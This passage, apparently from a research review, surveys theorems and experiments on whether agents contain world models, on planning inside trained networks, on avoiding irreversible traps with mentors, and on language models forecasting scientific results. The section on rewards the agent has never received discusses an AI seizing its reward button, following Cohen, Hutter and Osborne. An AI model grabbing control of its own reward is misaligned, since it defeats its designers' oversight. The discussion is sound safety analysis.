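Here P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and P̂ is the estimate of P from the agent's choices. The depth *n* must be greater than 1. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.053 at depth 201.

These numbers come from sampling error. Depth 51 allows 25 trials, because each trial uses two sub-goals, one for the action and one for its result, and the first choice uses one more. In 25 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads has a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing this by the square root of 0.9, which is one minus the failure rate, gives 0.105. Four times as many trials halve the error. Even an agent that fails most of the time must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound falls to 0.105 at depth 451.

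The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, the bound at depth 201 is about 0.01, as large as the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard while treating a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible. This is a serious gap for a theory of foresight because many of the outcomes most worth foreseeing are rare.

In a companion result, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose goals are all immediate need not have a model, even if it acts perfectly, because its choices do not narrow down how likely any given outcome is. To light a lamp at the next step, an agent needs to know only which button is more likely to work. It will press the same button whether the chances are 90% and 20% or 51% and 50%.

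The researchers also tested agents that were not reliable enough for the theorem to apply. They trained these agents on records of random actions in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on longer records could achieve deeper goals, and the researchers extracted more accurate models from them. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the models' average error still fell with goal depth at about the rate in the theorem.

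### What the agent has learned and how it learned it

Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can become good at many long-term goals without learning a world model. This contradicts Brooks's idea of using the world itself as the model, but their theorem doesn't rule out a robot like Herbert, which had only one task.

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much information the best policy for one reward function gives about the environment. Someone who starts with no idea what the environment is like gains exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits from learning that policy, where *n* is the number of states and *m* the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full model of such an environment can require 1,900 separate probabilities. A learner with one source of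 reward therefore needs only a small part of a world model, and many different environments would lead it to act in the same way.

A policy can also contain a model that the agent never uses. A long enough series of tide tables contains information about the moon's orbit, but a sailor can look up the time of high tide without thinking about the moon. Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy contains the model's information, and they acknowledge that the agent may not use it to plan.

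The theorem also doesn't show where the information came from, since it applies equally to policies produced by reward learning, natural selection or a programmer. The agents in the experiment learned from records of actions and their results, so they had evidence about the transitions their policies encoded. The proof gives no reason to think that an agent could know the result of an action without evidence from its own or someone else's experience.

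Richens and colleagues speculate that animals may have acquired world models because they had to achieve some goals at the first attempt, perhaps because failure could kill them. This is plausible, but the theorem supports the idea only loosely, because it assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. That assumption rules out death and traps, so the theorem doesn't cover the environments in which foresight matters most.

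### A model hidden in stored values

In the two-room example, a stored value contained no information about where a door led. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner's stored values do contain this information if they are accurate for enough different goals.

Suppose a door can lead to room A, B or C. For a goal that gives a reward of 10 in A, 5 in B and 0 in C, the learner values going through the door at 5. This value fits a door that always leads to B, but the door could also lead to A and C equally often. Now suppose the learner also values going through the door at 5 for a goal that gives a reward of 10 only in A, and at 0 for a goal that gives a reward of 10 only in B. The door must then lead to A half the time and to C the other half.

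One goal is usually enough for this method when every action has a fixed result, but when results are uncertain, it needs as many suitable goals as there are states. Letcher and colleagues developed a procedure called P-learning, which starts with a guess about where actions lead and adjusts that guess until it agrees with the learner's stored values. Ordinary reward learning instead adjusts the values until they agree with the environment.

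They applied it to a simulated arm that had learned to reach four positions. They extracted a model from the arm's values and trained new policies entirely inside that model. In tests, these policies were nearly optimal at goals the arm had never had, including turning at a certain speed, although its rewards had depended only on position. In another task, in which a car has to get up a hill, they found that agents with position goals and agents with speed goals had learned almost the same model.

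This is the clearest case of the first two views merging. A learner that stored only values had enough information to plan for new goals. But the arm did not pursue those goals by itself, and a separate program had to extract the model and practise in it. The arm had also moved at various speeds while learning to reach positions, so the new policies served new goals but relied on movements whose results the arm had already experienced.

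### Random choices, hidden states and uneven skill

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If the agent chooses at random, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin at every either-or goal would fail half the time without knowing anything.

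Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening in each trial. A perfect agent choosing between one success and three failures in a row picks the failures, which have a 34% chance. If the alternative is four failures in a row, which have a 24% chance, the agent picks the single success. From these two choices, an examiner can work out that the event's probability is between about 28% and 32%.

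Cifuentes points out that the result for hidden states is less impressive than it sounds. An agent that could see nothing would pass the tests if it made the right first choice and then moved at random, because with unlimited time it would eventually complete the trials by accident. It would need to know the relevant probability, but not where it is or whether it has achieved the goal. If slowness were penalized, moving at random might not be enough, and the proof might fail.

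Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, takes a more useful approach to hidden states by asking what an agent must remember. Suppose a robot faces a closed drawer. On some days it has seen someone put a cup inside, and on others take the cup out. The drawer looks the same either way, so the robot must remember what it saw to bet reliably on what is inside. Nayebi proves that an agent whose memory mixes up such histories can't have a low average failure rate on such bets.

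A simple bet reveals only part of what the agent knows. The robot will bet that the cup is there whether it thinks the chance is 60% or 90%. To tell these apart, an examiner can offer it a choice between betting on the cup and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers betting on the cup to a lottery with a 70% chance of winning, but not to one with an 80% chance, it must think the chance that the cup is there is between 70% and 80%.

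Nayebi's theorems also require good performance only on average. An agent that picks a 38% alternative over a 62% one a quarter of the time has a failure rate of about 0.1 on that test, so a low average failure rate limits how often it can make clear mistakes. Requiring a low average is more realistic than requiring a guarantee for every goal, since *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that some agents can't offer such a guarantee at every depth. If an agent never chooses at random, looks only at its goal and the current state, and is imperfect, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which its failure rate is higher.

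Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may know exactly what happens when it submits an order but be wrong about pages it never uses. The test can show that the agent is reliable on the transitions that matter for a task, but the examiner has to know each transition's true probability. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, reach a similar conclusion about robots. They prove that a robot that can follow people's instructions must have a partial model of the actions this involves. It may know what happens when it grasps a block beside its hand but not when it reaches for one across the room.

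The weaker theorems fit real agents better but prove less about them. Nayebi notes that no theorem can prove an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. An agent's success at familiar tasks is therefore poor evidence that it could foresee the result of an action that none of those tasks involved.

### Agents that cope with changes to the environment

In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt considered an agent that makes a decision after someone has altered its environment. The agent knows what changed but has not practiced under the new conditions. They proved that if its decisions stay close to the best possible under a wide enough range of changes, it must have learned an approximate causal model, and that the model must be exact if its decisions are perfect.

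The barometer example shows why. After someone pushes the needle down, the chance of a storm is 45% in our world and 73% in a world where the needle controls the weather. Suppose an umbrella is worth carrying only when the chance of a storm is above 60%. An agent that decides correctly after the push will leave the umbrella at home in our world and take it in the other, so an examiner can tell from its decision which world it has learned about.

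Richens and colleagues compare this result with their later theorem and conclude that coping with new environments takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in one environment. An agent can achieve any goal if it knows how likely each action is to be followed by both a low barometer needle and low pressure. It doesn't need to know which of the two affects the other until someone interferes with one of them.

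Nayebi shows that an agent's choices can reveal the effects of interventions but generally not counterfactuals, in Pearl's sense of those terms. To choose well, an agent needs to know only how likely each action is to work. Its choices therefore can't show whether another action would have worked on an occasion when the first one failed, and neither can the results of a medical trial. The exception is an environment in which the result of every action is certain.

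These theorems support the third view by showing that some kinds of competence require causal knowledge, but they don't show that an agent can get this knowledge just by watching.

### Look-ahead inside trained networks

Theorems of this kind can't show whether an agent plans, so some researchers have examined networks directly. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally uses its network to guide a search through possible moves. They turned off the search and had the network pick a move in a single pass, to see whether it looked ahead to later moves on its own.

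Researchers tested a chess-playing network on puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly different position and copied some of the network's internal activity from that position into its processing of the original, one square at a time. Copying the activity for a square that would matter only two turns later often disrupted the network's choice of move, while most other squares had little effect. The researchers also trained a simple program to predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity, and it was right 92% of the time.

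This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves, since altering that information changed what it did. It is weaker evidence that reward alone produces look-ahead, because Leela's network learned partly by imitating moves that the full program found by searching ahead with the real rules of chess.

Thomas Bush and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by studying an agent that had learned the puzzle game Sokoban from reward, without being given a world model or a search algorithm to imitate. In Sokoban, the player must push boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them. A player who doesn't look ahead can therefore make a puzzle impossible with one push, such as one that puts a box in a corner.

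The researchers trained simple programs to predict from the agent's internal activity which way it would push a box off each square. With these programs, they could often see a whole route before the agent moved. The agent seemed to extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and to change a route when it led to a problem. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different route, the agent usually took that route. Giving it extra time before its first move also improved its plans.

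This is the strongest evidence so far that reward can produce planning, because the researchers both read the plans and changed them. The network's design probably helped, since it repeats the same computation several times before each move. The agent also learned from hundreds of millions of moves, and it must have trapped a great many boxes during training. Those mistakes did no lasting harm, because each new puzzle starts with all the boxes free. The agent could then avoid traps in puzzles it had never seen, which is foresight about new combinations of familiar moves.

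In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a simpler kind of planning in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit", and the line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended with "green" but didn't rhyme.

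The model had learned mainly by predicting the next word of existing text. Writers often choose a word to set up a later rhyme, so working out that rhyme may help a system predict the next word, even though the task seems to reward only immediate success. The experiment shows that the model selected a rhyme word in advance and found a way to reach it, but not that it can predict what an untried action would do in the world.

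### Orbits without Newton's law

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found in 2025 that a network can predict events extremely well without learning what produces them. They trained a network on the paths of planets in many simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict later positions very accurately. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Anyone who knows this law can work out the paths, so the researchers asked whether the network had learned it.

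They then trained the network further to predict the forces. If it had represented the paths in terms of Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. Instead, it predicted forces badly, and when the researchers used a program to find a formula that matched its predictions, the formula made no physical sense. Repeating this with other samples of solar systems produced different wrong formulas. The network seemed to have learned many separate rules for continuing a path.

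Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them, so good predictions don't require knowledge of forces. But Newton's law can also predict what would happen if someone fired a rocket to push a planet out of its orbit, which a rule for continuing normal orbits can't do.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks tended to treat different positions as alike if they allowed the same next moves. This fits Richens and colleagues' result about immediate goals, since a network that has to predict only the next legal move needs no further information about the board. The orbit network doesn't contradict their main theorem, because it had no goals to choose between and took no actions.

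The failure may also depend on how the network learns. Ziming Liu and colleagues reported in 2026 that a similar network learned to represent forces when it saw only the most recent positions. With a longer history, it could fit an ellipse to the path, as Kepler did. Both solutions predict ordinary orbits, so the preference for Newton's law came from the assumption the researchers imposed by limiting the history, rather than from the data.

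### Rewards the agent has never received

What reward learning produces also matters for the safety of AI systems. Suppose a robot learns to put away rubbish because a person presses a button to reward it each time. The robot could get far more reward by taking the button and pressing it all day. It has never done this, and its designers would like to know whether it will.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system trained with reward need not seek reward. Reward strengthens the thoughts and habits that came before it. Suppose a robot is rewarded in training for picking up rubbish, but could also get reward by pressing a button. Training strengthens its tendencies to notice rubbish and pick it up, and it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button. Even if it later learns that pressing the button produces reward,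 it may have no more reason to press it than a person has to try a drug just because they know it is addictive.

A robot that relied on stored values would behave as Turner expects, because its value for taking the button would still be at its starting point. The reply is that an agent with a world model can pursue a reward it has never received. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent that plans to maximize reward will consider how the reward reaches it. Its experience is equally consistent with reward coming from a tidy room or from the button. The agent has reason to test which explanation is right, and to take control of the button if that is the source.

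The two arguments concern different agents. A planner like MuZero chooses actions by their predicted reward, so if its model correctly predicts a large reward for taking the button, it will take the button. Another robot with an equally good model might judge predicted outcomes by how tidy the room is, so it would foresee the reward and carry on tidying. The robots differ in how they value the outcomes they predict, and we can't infer that from a theorem that shows only that an agent has a world model.

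Turner's argument is therefore strongest for agents that don't plan, but findings in this field make it harder to be sure that an agent doesn't. Bush and colleagues' agent learned to plan although nobody gave it a model, and Letcher and colleagues extracted enough information from an arm's stored values to pursue goals the arm had never had. A robot that never touched the button in training has had no chance to learn the habit. But to predict what it will do when it works out what the button does, its designers would also need to know whether it plans and how it scores the results.

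## How a learner can avoid a mistake it could make only once

A learner can use what it learns from most mistakes, but not from one that leads into a trap. If it has neither inherited the right behaviour nor heard of the danger from others, it can avoid such a mistake only by foresight or luck.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the basic difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner has two untried actions. One leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and the learner has observed nothing that shows which is which. No method of learning can guarantee a good result, because the only way to test an action is to take it.

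Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point with two possible worlds. In the first, action A gives a reward of 1 at every step, and action B leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the effects of A and B are swapped. A learner that starts with A 80% of the time will usually do well in the first world, but it has an 80% chance of getting stuck at 0 in the second. Whatever odds it chooses, its chance of getting stuck is at least 50% in at least one of the two worlds. Once stuck, it earns 1 less than the best policy at every step, so its total shortfall, or regret, is about a million after a million steps.

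Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming either that the learner can recover from any mistake or that it returns to its starting point from time to time, as the Sokoban agent did with each new puzzle. Kosoy points out that learners designed for these conditions eventually enter every trap they encounter if they explore at random. A robot that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stepping off a roof each time it passes the edge has a 63% chance of falling within 1,000 passes.

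Other theorists compare the learner only with the best it could do from its current state. Plaut and colleagues object that, by this standard, an agent in Hell counts as successful because no other action would help it.

### How a trap changes the odds

Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. A known action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, which is worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5 in total. An untried action gives either no reward, with probability p, or a reward of 1 at every step forever, which is worth 10.

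If the learner can return to the known action after one bad step, a failed attempt still leaves it with 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Trying is worthwhile when

10 × (1 − p) + 4.5 × p > 5, so p must be below about 0.91

If the bad result is a trap, a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, and the condition becomes

10 × (1 − p) > 5, so p must be below 0.5

A learner that mistakes a trap for a temporary setback will therefore take risks it should refuse. If p is 0.7, it will try the action, even though acting is worth only 3 on average and staying put is worth 5.

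The more patient the learner is, the further apart the limits on p are for reversible actions and traps. If a reward one step later counts for 0.99 times as much, the learner should try a reversible action unless p is above about 0.99, while the limit for a trap is still 0.5. A patient learner that can always return hardly needs to know p, because it can try almost anything once and see what happens, but when it can't return, a poor estimate of p may ruin it. In both cases, the learner has to estimate p without trying the action.

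### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are certain to eventually act as well as possible in every computable environment. They proved that, under one assumption about the real environment, such an agent will end up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

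An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each next observation and reward from the history so far. These environments can contain traps, unlike those in the world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy approaches the best value still available from its current position. Even an agent in a trap meets this requirement, which is therefore weak, so it is surprising that the requirement is fatal to the agent.

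The assumption, called No Heaven, is that no course of action in the real environment keeps rewards close to the maximum for ever. The theorem covers any event, including the agent's destruction, however one defines it. An agent is incapacitated if, after some time, it no longer gets recognisable opportunities to destroy itself with more than a negligible chance of success. Such an agent probably has few abilities, because an agent with many nearly always has some way to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues observe that even a pen gives people this ability, as staff at mental hospitals know.

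To see why the theorem holds, suppose a robot often passes an unmarked button, has pressed it five times, and will never press it again. Some computable environment matches the robot's real one until the sixth press, then gives maximum reward forever. The robot's experience is the same in both environments, so it never presses the button in either. In the second environment it therefore keeps passing up maximum reward, while its own rewards stay short of that by the No Heaven assumption. This contradicts the guarantee that the robot will become optimal in every computable environment, so it must press the button a sixth time. The same argument applies to the seventh press and every press after it.

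The argument applies to any course of action that a program could specify, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one such course has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot each time, the robot's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.004%. The robot can avoid destruction only if the opportunities to take that course stop, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

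As a child, one researcher wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out.

The theorem doesn't establish how long the agent will last, and it depends on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment, however absurd. The conclusion no longer follows if a designer can rule out the environment where the next jump leads to heaven. Asymptotic optimality is also most useful where mistakes do the least lasting harm. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, connects it to low regret, but only in environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes.

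### Why a Bayesian agent can stop exploring

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each environment the agent considers possible. It updates these probabilities as it learns and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, does this for all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, so the theorem about destruction doesn't apply to it. AIXI can give the world in which the next jump leads to heaven so little weight that jumping isn't worth the risk.

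Cohen and colleagues give an example in which such an agent stops exploring. One action always pays 0.5 a step. Another pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 a step from then on, and there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. The agent thinks there is a 25% chance that the second action pays from the very first step. They scale values so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 in total, and a reward one step later again counts for 0.9 times as much. Trying the second action once at the start is then worth

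0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

This is more than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it assigns a 99% probability to the date never coming. Another attempt is now worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the date was step 1,000, it never discovers this. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the agent stops because it has calculated that seeking more information would lose more reward than it is likely to gain.

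A Bayesian agent can still take an action that ruins it. In the earlier example, an agent whose prior puts p at 0.3 will try the untried action. If that estimate is right, it has a 30% chance of being ruined. If its prior is badly wrong, ruin may be almost certain.

A prior can also make an agent far too cautious. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how to construct a "dogmatic prior" for any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as never leaving a certain room. The prior gives about 91% of its weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but gives no reward ever again once it disobeys. The rest goes to an ordinary mixture of computable worlds. Both parts predict the same events as long as the agent obeys, so nothing it observes while obeying can reduce the 91%. If total reward is scaled to lie between 0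 and 1, the agent expects at most about 0.09 from disobeying, so it will obey as long as it expects more than 0.1 from obeying.

This prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, so the agent hasn't ruled out that leaving the room is safe. It could leave and learn that the threat was empty, but its beliefs make that look like a terrible gamble. An agent facing a real trap would behave the same way, and neither agent can find out which case it is in without risking the trap. An agent can use Bayesian reasoning to decide how to act on its estimate of p, but that doesn't guarantee the estimate is sensible.

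### Known limits and ways back

Designers can supply some of the missing knowledge. Plaut and colleagues describe methods that start the agent with a list of the actions that cause catastrophe. Others give the agent a policy known to be completely safe and periodically return the agent to its starting point. A list of catastrophic actions makes the Heaven or Hell problem easy, but someone else has to work out first which action leads to Hell. The list also leaves out dangers that its writer didn't think of.

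Cohen and colleagues list several less demanding methods. An agent can limit itself to actions that will probably let it return to its current state, or stay in states similar to those it has observed. The first method still requires foresight, because it needs a model that can predict whether an untried action is reversible. The agent can also practise in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. Kosoy warns that this isn't enough for tasks such as surgery or controlling a spacecraft if the simulation leaves out important details of the physical world.

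### Asking a mentor

A machine can ask someone who knows more, as an infant at the edge of a visual cliff looks to its mother. In Kosoy's method, the agent can let an advisor choose its next action and then watch what happens. The advisor can be mediocre in other ways, but it must never enter a trap and must have at least some small chance of choosing the best long-term action in each situation.

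The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. For a while it follows the policy that would be best if one of these hypotheses were true, then it picks another according to their current probabilities. Before each step, it checks whether any hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor would never take the action it is about to take. If one does, the agent asks the advisor to act instead. Each request helps it eliminate hypotheses, so it needs to ask less and less often.

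Kosoy proved that the agent's regret grows more slowly than the length of time it plans for. If that length increases 16-fold, the limit on regret increases about 8-fold and the limit on requests about 2-fold. Regret is measured against the best policy, so the agent can learn to do much better than its advisor. The proof requires a finite number of states and actions and a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. A small risk of disaster remains because the agent discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely, and one of them may be true.

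*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows far more complicated worlds, in which the same state may never occur twice. The agent considers its most probable world models, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a chosen total, such as 95%. It judges each plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts.

Suppose a known action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the agent has three models of an untried action. Two of them, with probabilities of 90% and 2%, predict a reward of 1 per step. The third, with a probability of 8%, predicts 0 forever. The untried action's expected reward is 0.92 per step, so an ordinary Bayesian agent takes it. An agent that is 95% pessimistic has to consider the 8% model as well as the 90% one, so it refuses. At 85%, it would consider only the 90% model and take the action.

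Such an agent would explore very little by itself, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose. It is more likely to do so when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst case. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor would from the same position, while its chance of letting the mentor choose falls towards 0. They also proved that, with enough pessimism, the agent will probably never cause a given unprecedented event unless the mentor has caused it first. The designers have to limit how complicated the event can be, but they don't have to describe it.

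This is the nearest thing to protection against dangers that nobody has thought of, but the agent can't tell a first disaster from a first success, so it may also refuse to produce a new cure. The calculations are also impossible in general, and the guarantee holds only if the true environment is among the agent's models.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) scores each action by its chance of avoiding catastrophe, without using Bayesian probabilities, and multiplies these chances to get the overall chance of avoiding it. Small risks add up over many steps, so a low average risk is not enough, and the learner's total risk has to shrink towards the mentor's.

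Asking a mentor for help provably doesn't always work. In some situations, any agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. This is because the mentor's behaviour can be so intricate that the agent can't predict it well enough from past answers. But the agent can succeed while asking less and less often if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough that it would be learnable if mistakes were harmless.

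The agent also needs to transfer what it learns between similar states. Suppose it copies an action the mentor took in one state when it is in another. Plaut and colleagues assume that this changes safety, compared with taking the mentor's action for the new state, by at most a constant L times the distance between the two states. If L is 0.1 and the states are 0.02 apart, copying adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

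Whether similar states carry similar risks depends on how one describes a state. A 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray probably carries much the same risk of cancer as a 3.1-millimetre one. But if the risk jumped sharply above 3 millimetres, a description that recorded only size would make two cases with very different risks look similar. An agent that relied on it would judge a case safe when it needed help.

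In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that pursue reward and whose actions can have permanent effects. The agent uses an ordinary learning method to choose an action, then checks whether the mentor has taken the same action in a sufficiently similar state. If not, it asks the mentor. It also asks occasionally at random so that it keeps learning. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with the mentor's from the same starting point, so if the agent enters a trap the mentor would have avoided, the lost reward counts against it even if it acts as well as possible afterwards.

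They proved that both regret and requests for help grow more slowly than time. Average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks therefore approach 0. Apart from factors that grow more slowly or not at all, both are limited by

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

T is the number of steps, and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Halving this limit as a share of all steps requires multiplying T by 16 if n is 1, by 4,096 if n is 5, and by about 4.2 million if n is 10.

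The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state, can measure exactly how far it is from earlier states in which it asked the mentor, and knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. That class has to be simple in a precise mathematical sense, and some versions of the proof also require that the next state is never too predictable. The number of possible states can be infinite, and the agent needs no other knowledge of its environment. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor does, so low regret doesn't keep the agent out of Hell if the mentor would enter it.

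Plaut and colleagues say that the method isn't ready for practical use. It relies on measuring distances exactly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. Their agent also can't learn from a narrow escape, the way a person may become more careful after food poisoning. They have shown that an agent can become independent in a dangerous world without trying everything, if it starts with a trustworthy mentor and a reliable sense of similarity.

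### Two calculations about nuclear explosions

The physicists planning the first nuclear bomb had no mentor who had seen one explode. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy released might heat more air until the reaction spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was extremely unlikely, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

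Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the test. Such a fire can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it. They assumed very high rates of fusion and compared the energy gained with the energy lost as radiation. Losses exceeded gains at every temperature, by a factor of about 1.6 in the worst case. Heating enough air would also have required a much larger bomb than any then under consideration. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

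In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the wartime project, had told her he would have stopped it if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that there had ever been such a chance. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that a very small calculated risk means little if the chance that the calculation is wrong is much larger.

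Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, shows that such a calculation can go wrong. Its designers expected a yield equivalent to about 5 or 6 million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15 million tons. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men on board, one of whom died that September.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it, and the tritium then fuses and releases energy. The designers mistakenly expected the other 60%, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing. A fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium produced more fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

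Konopinski, Marvin and Teller didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate high enough to cover the dangerous possibilities, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent judges a plan by its worst plausible result. The designers of Castle Bravo instead relied on a best estimate that left out an important reaction. More pessimism about the reactions they had included would not have revealed the missing one. According to the historian Richard Rhodes, researchers had measured lithium's reactions before the test, but their technique missed what fast neutrons do to lithium-7.

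## What language models foresee from the recorded experience of others

When a mistake would be too harmful to make, a learner may be able to read about someone who has already made it. Language models rely on such accounts more than any person could. They learn mainly by predicting the next word of text that people have written, so most of what they know about how actions turn out is reported experience.

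A system can predict events in general and still fail to predict the result of its own next action. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, imagine a household robot that opens a window to let out smoke. It doesn't foresee that the wind will blow loose papers into a spill, although a language model could easily explain what wind does to paper.

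### Predicting results the model has not read

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt et al., 2024) tested language models and 171 neuroscientists on 200 pairs of abstracts. Each pair contained a real abstract from a neuroscience journal and a version altered to report a substantially different result. The neuroscientists chose the version they thought was real, and a model's choice was the version to which it assigned the higher probability. The models were correct 81.4% of the time on average, and the neuroscientists 63.4%. Guessing would give 50%. Neuroscientists who rated themselves among the most knowledgeable on a question were correct 66.2% of the time.

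The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the abstracts. A model that has memorised a passage predicts its words much more easily than the text's complexity would suggest. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the abstracts did not. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although drafts of the early papers were more likely to be in their training data.

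This test is easier than real prediction because one of the two results shown is correct. A model might also detect signs of editing. But the models did much worse when Luo and colleagues showed them only the altered sentences, so they must have been using the rest of the abstract, including its description of the methods.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025, so that they would not be in the models' training data. Some questions were multiple choice, while others required a number or a description. The models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%.

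The experts' one large advantage was knowing when they could predict a result. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the experiments they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models were about 20% accurate however confident they were. A scientist could therefore skip some experiments on an expert's advice, but would not know which of a model's predictions to trust.

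Models may do better when they only have to compare two ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that predicted which of two AI research ideas would work better. It was right on 29 of 45 pairs (64.4%), while the majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%). With so few pairs, luck could explain much of the difference.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that models were much better at predicting how an advance would happen than whether it would. Given four possible approaches to a problem, GPT-5.4 picked the one that later succeeded 79% of the time. When asked whether a particular advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no". However, it did about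 equally badly on advances from before its training data ended, which it could have read about, so its low score on these questions is weak evidence that it lacks foresight in particular.

### Predicting the effects of interventions

Models have done better at predicting experiments on people. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* found that GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 American survey experiments about as accurately as pooled human forecasts. The researchers had the model simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of a survey, then compared the simulated answers between versions. An earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, and 0.90 for studies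 that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended. But the model consistently overestimated the size of the effects.

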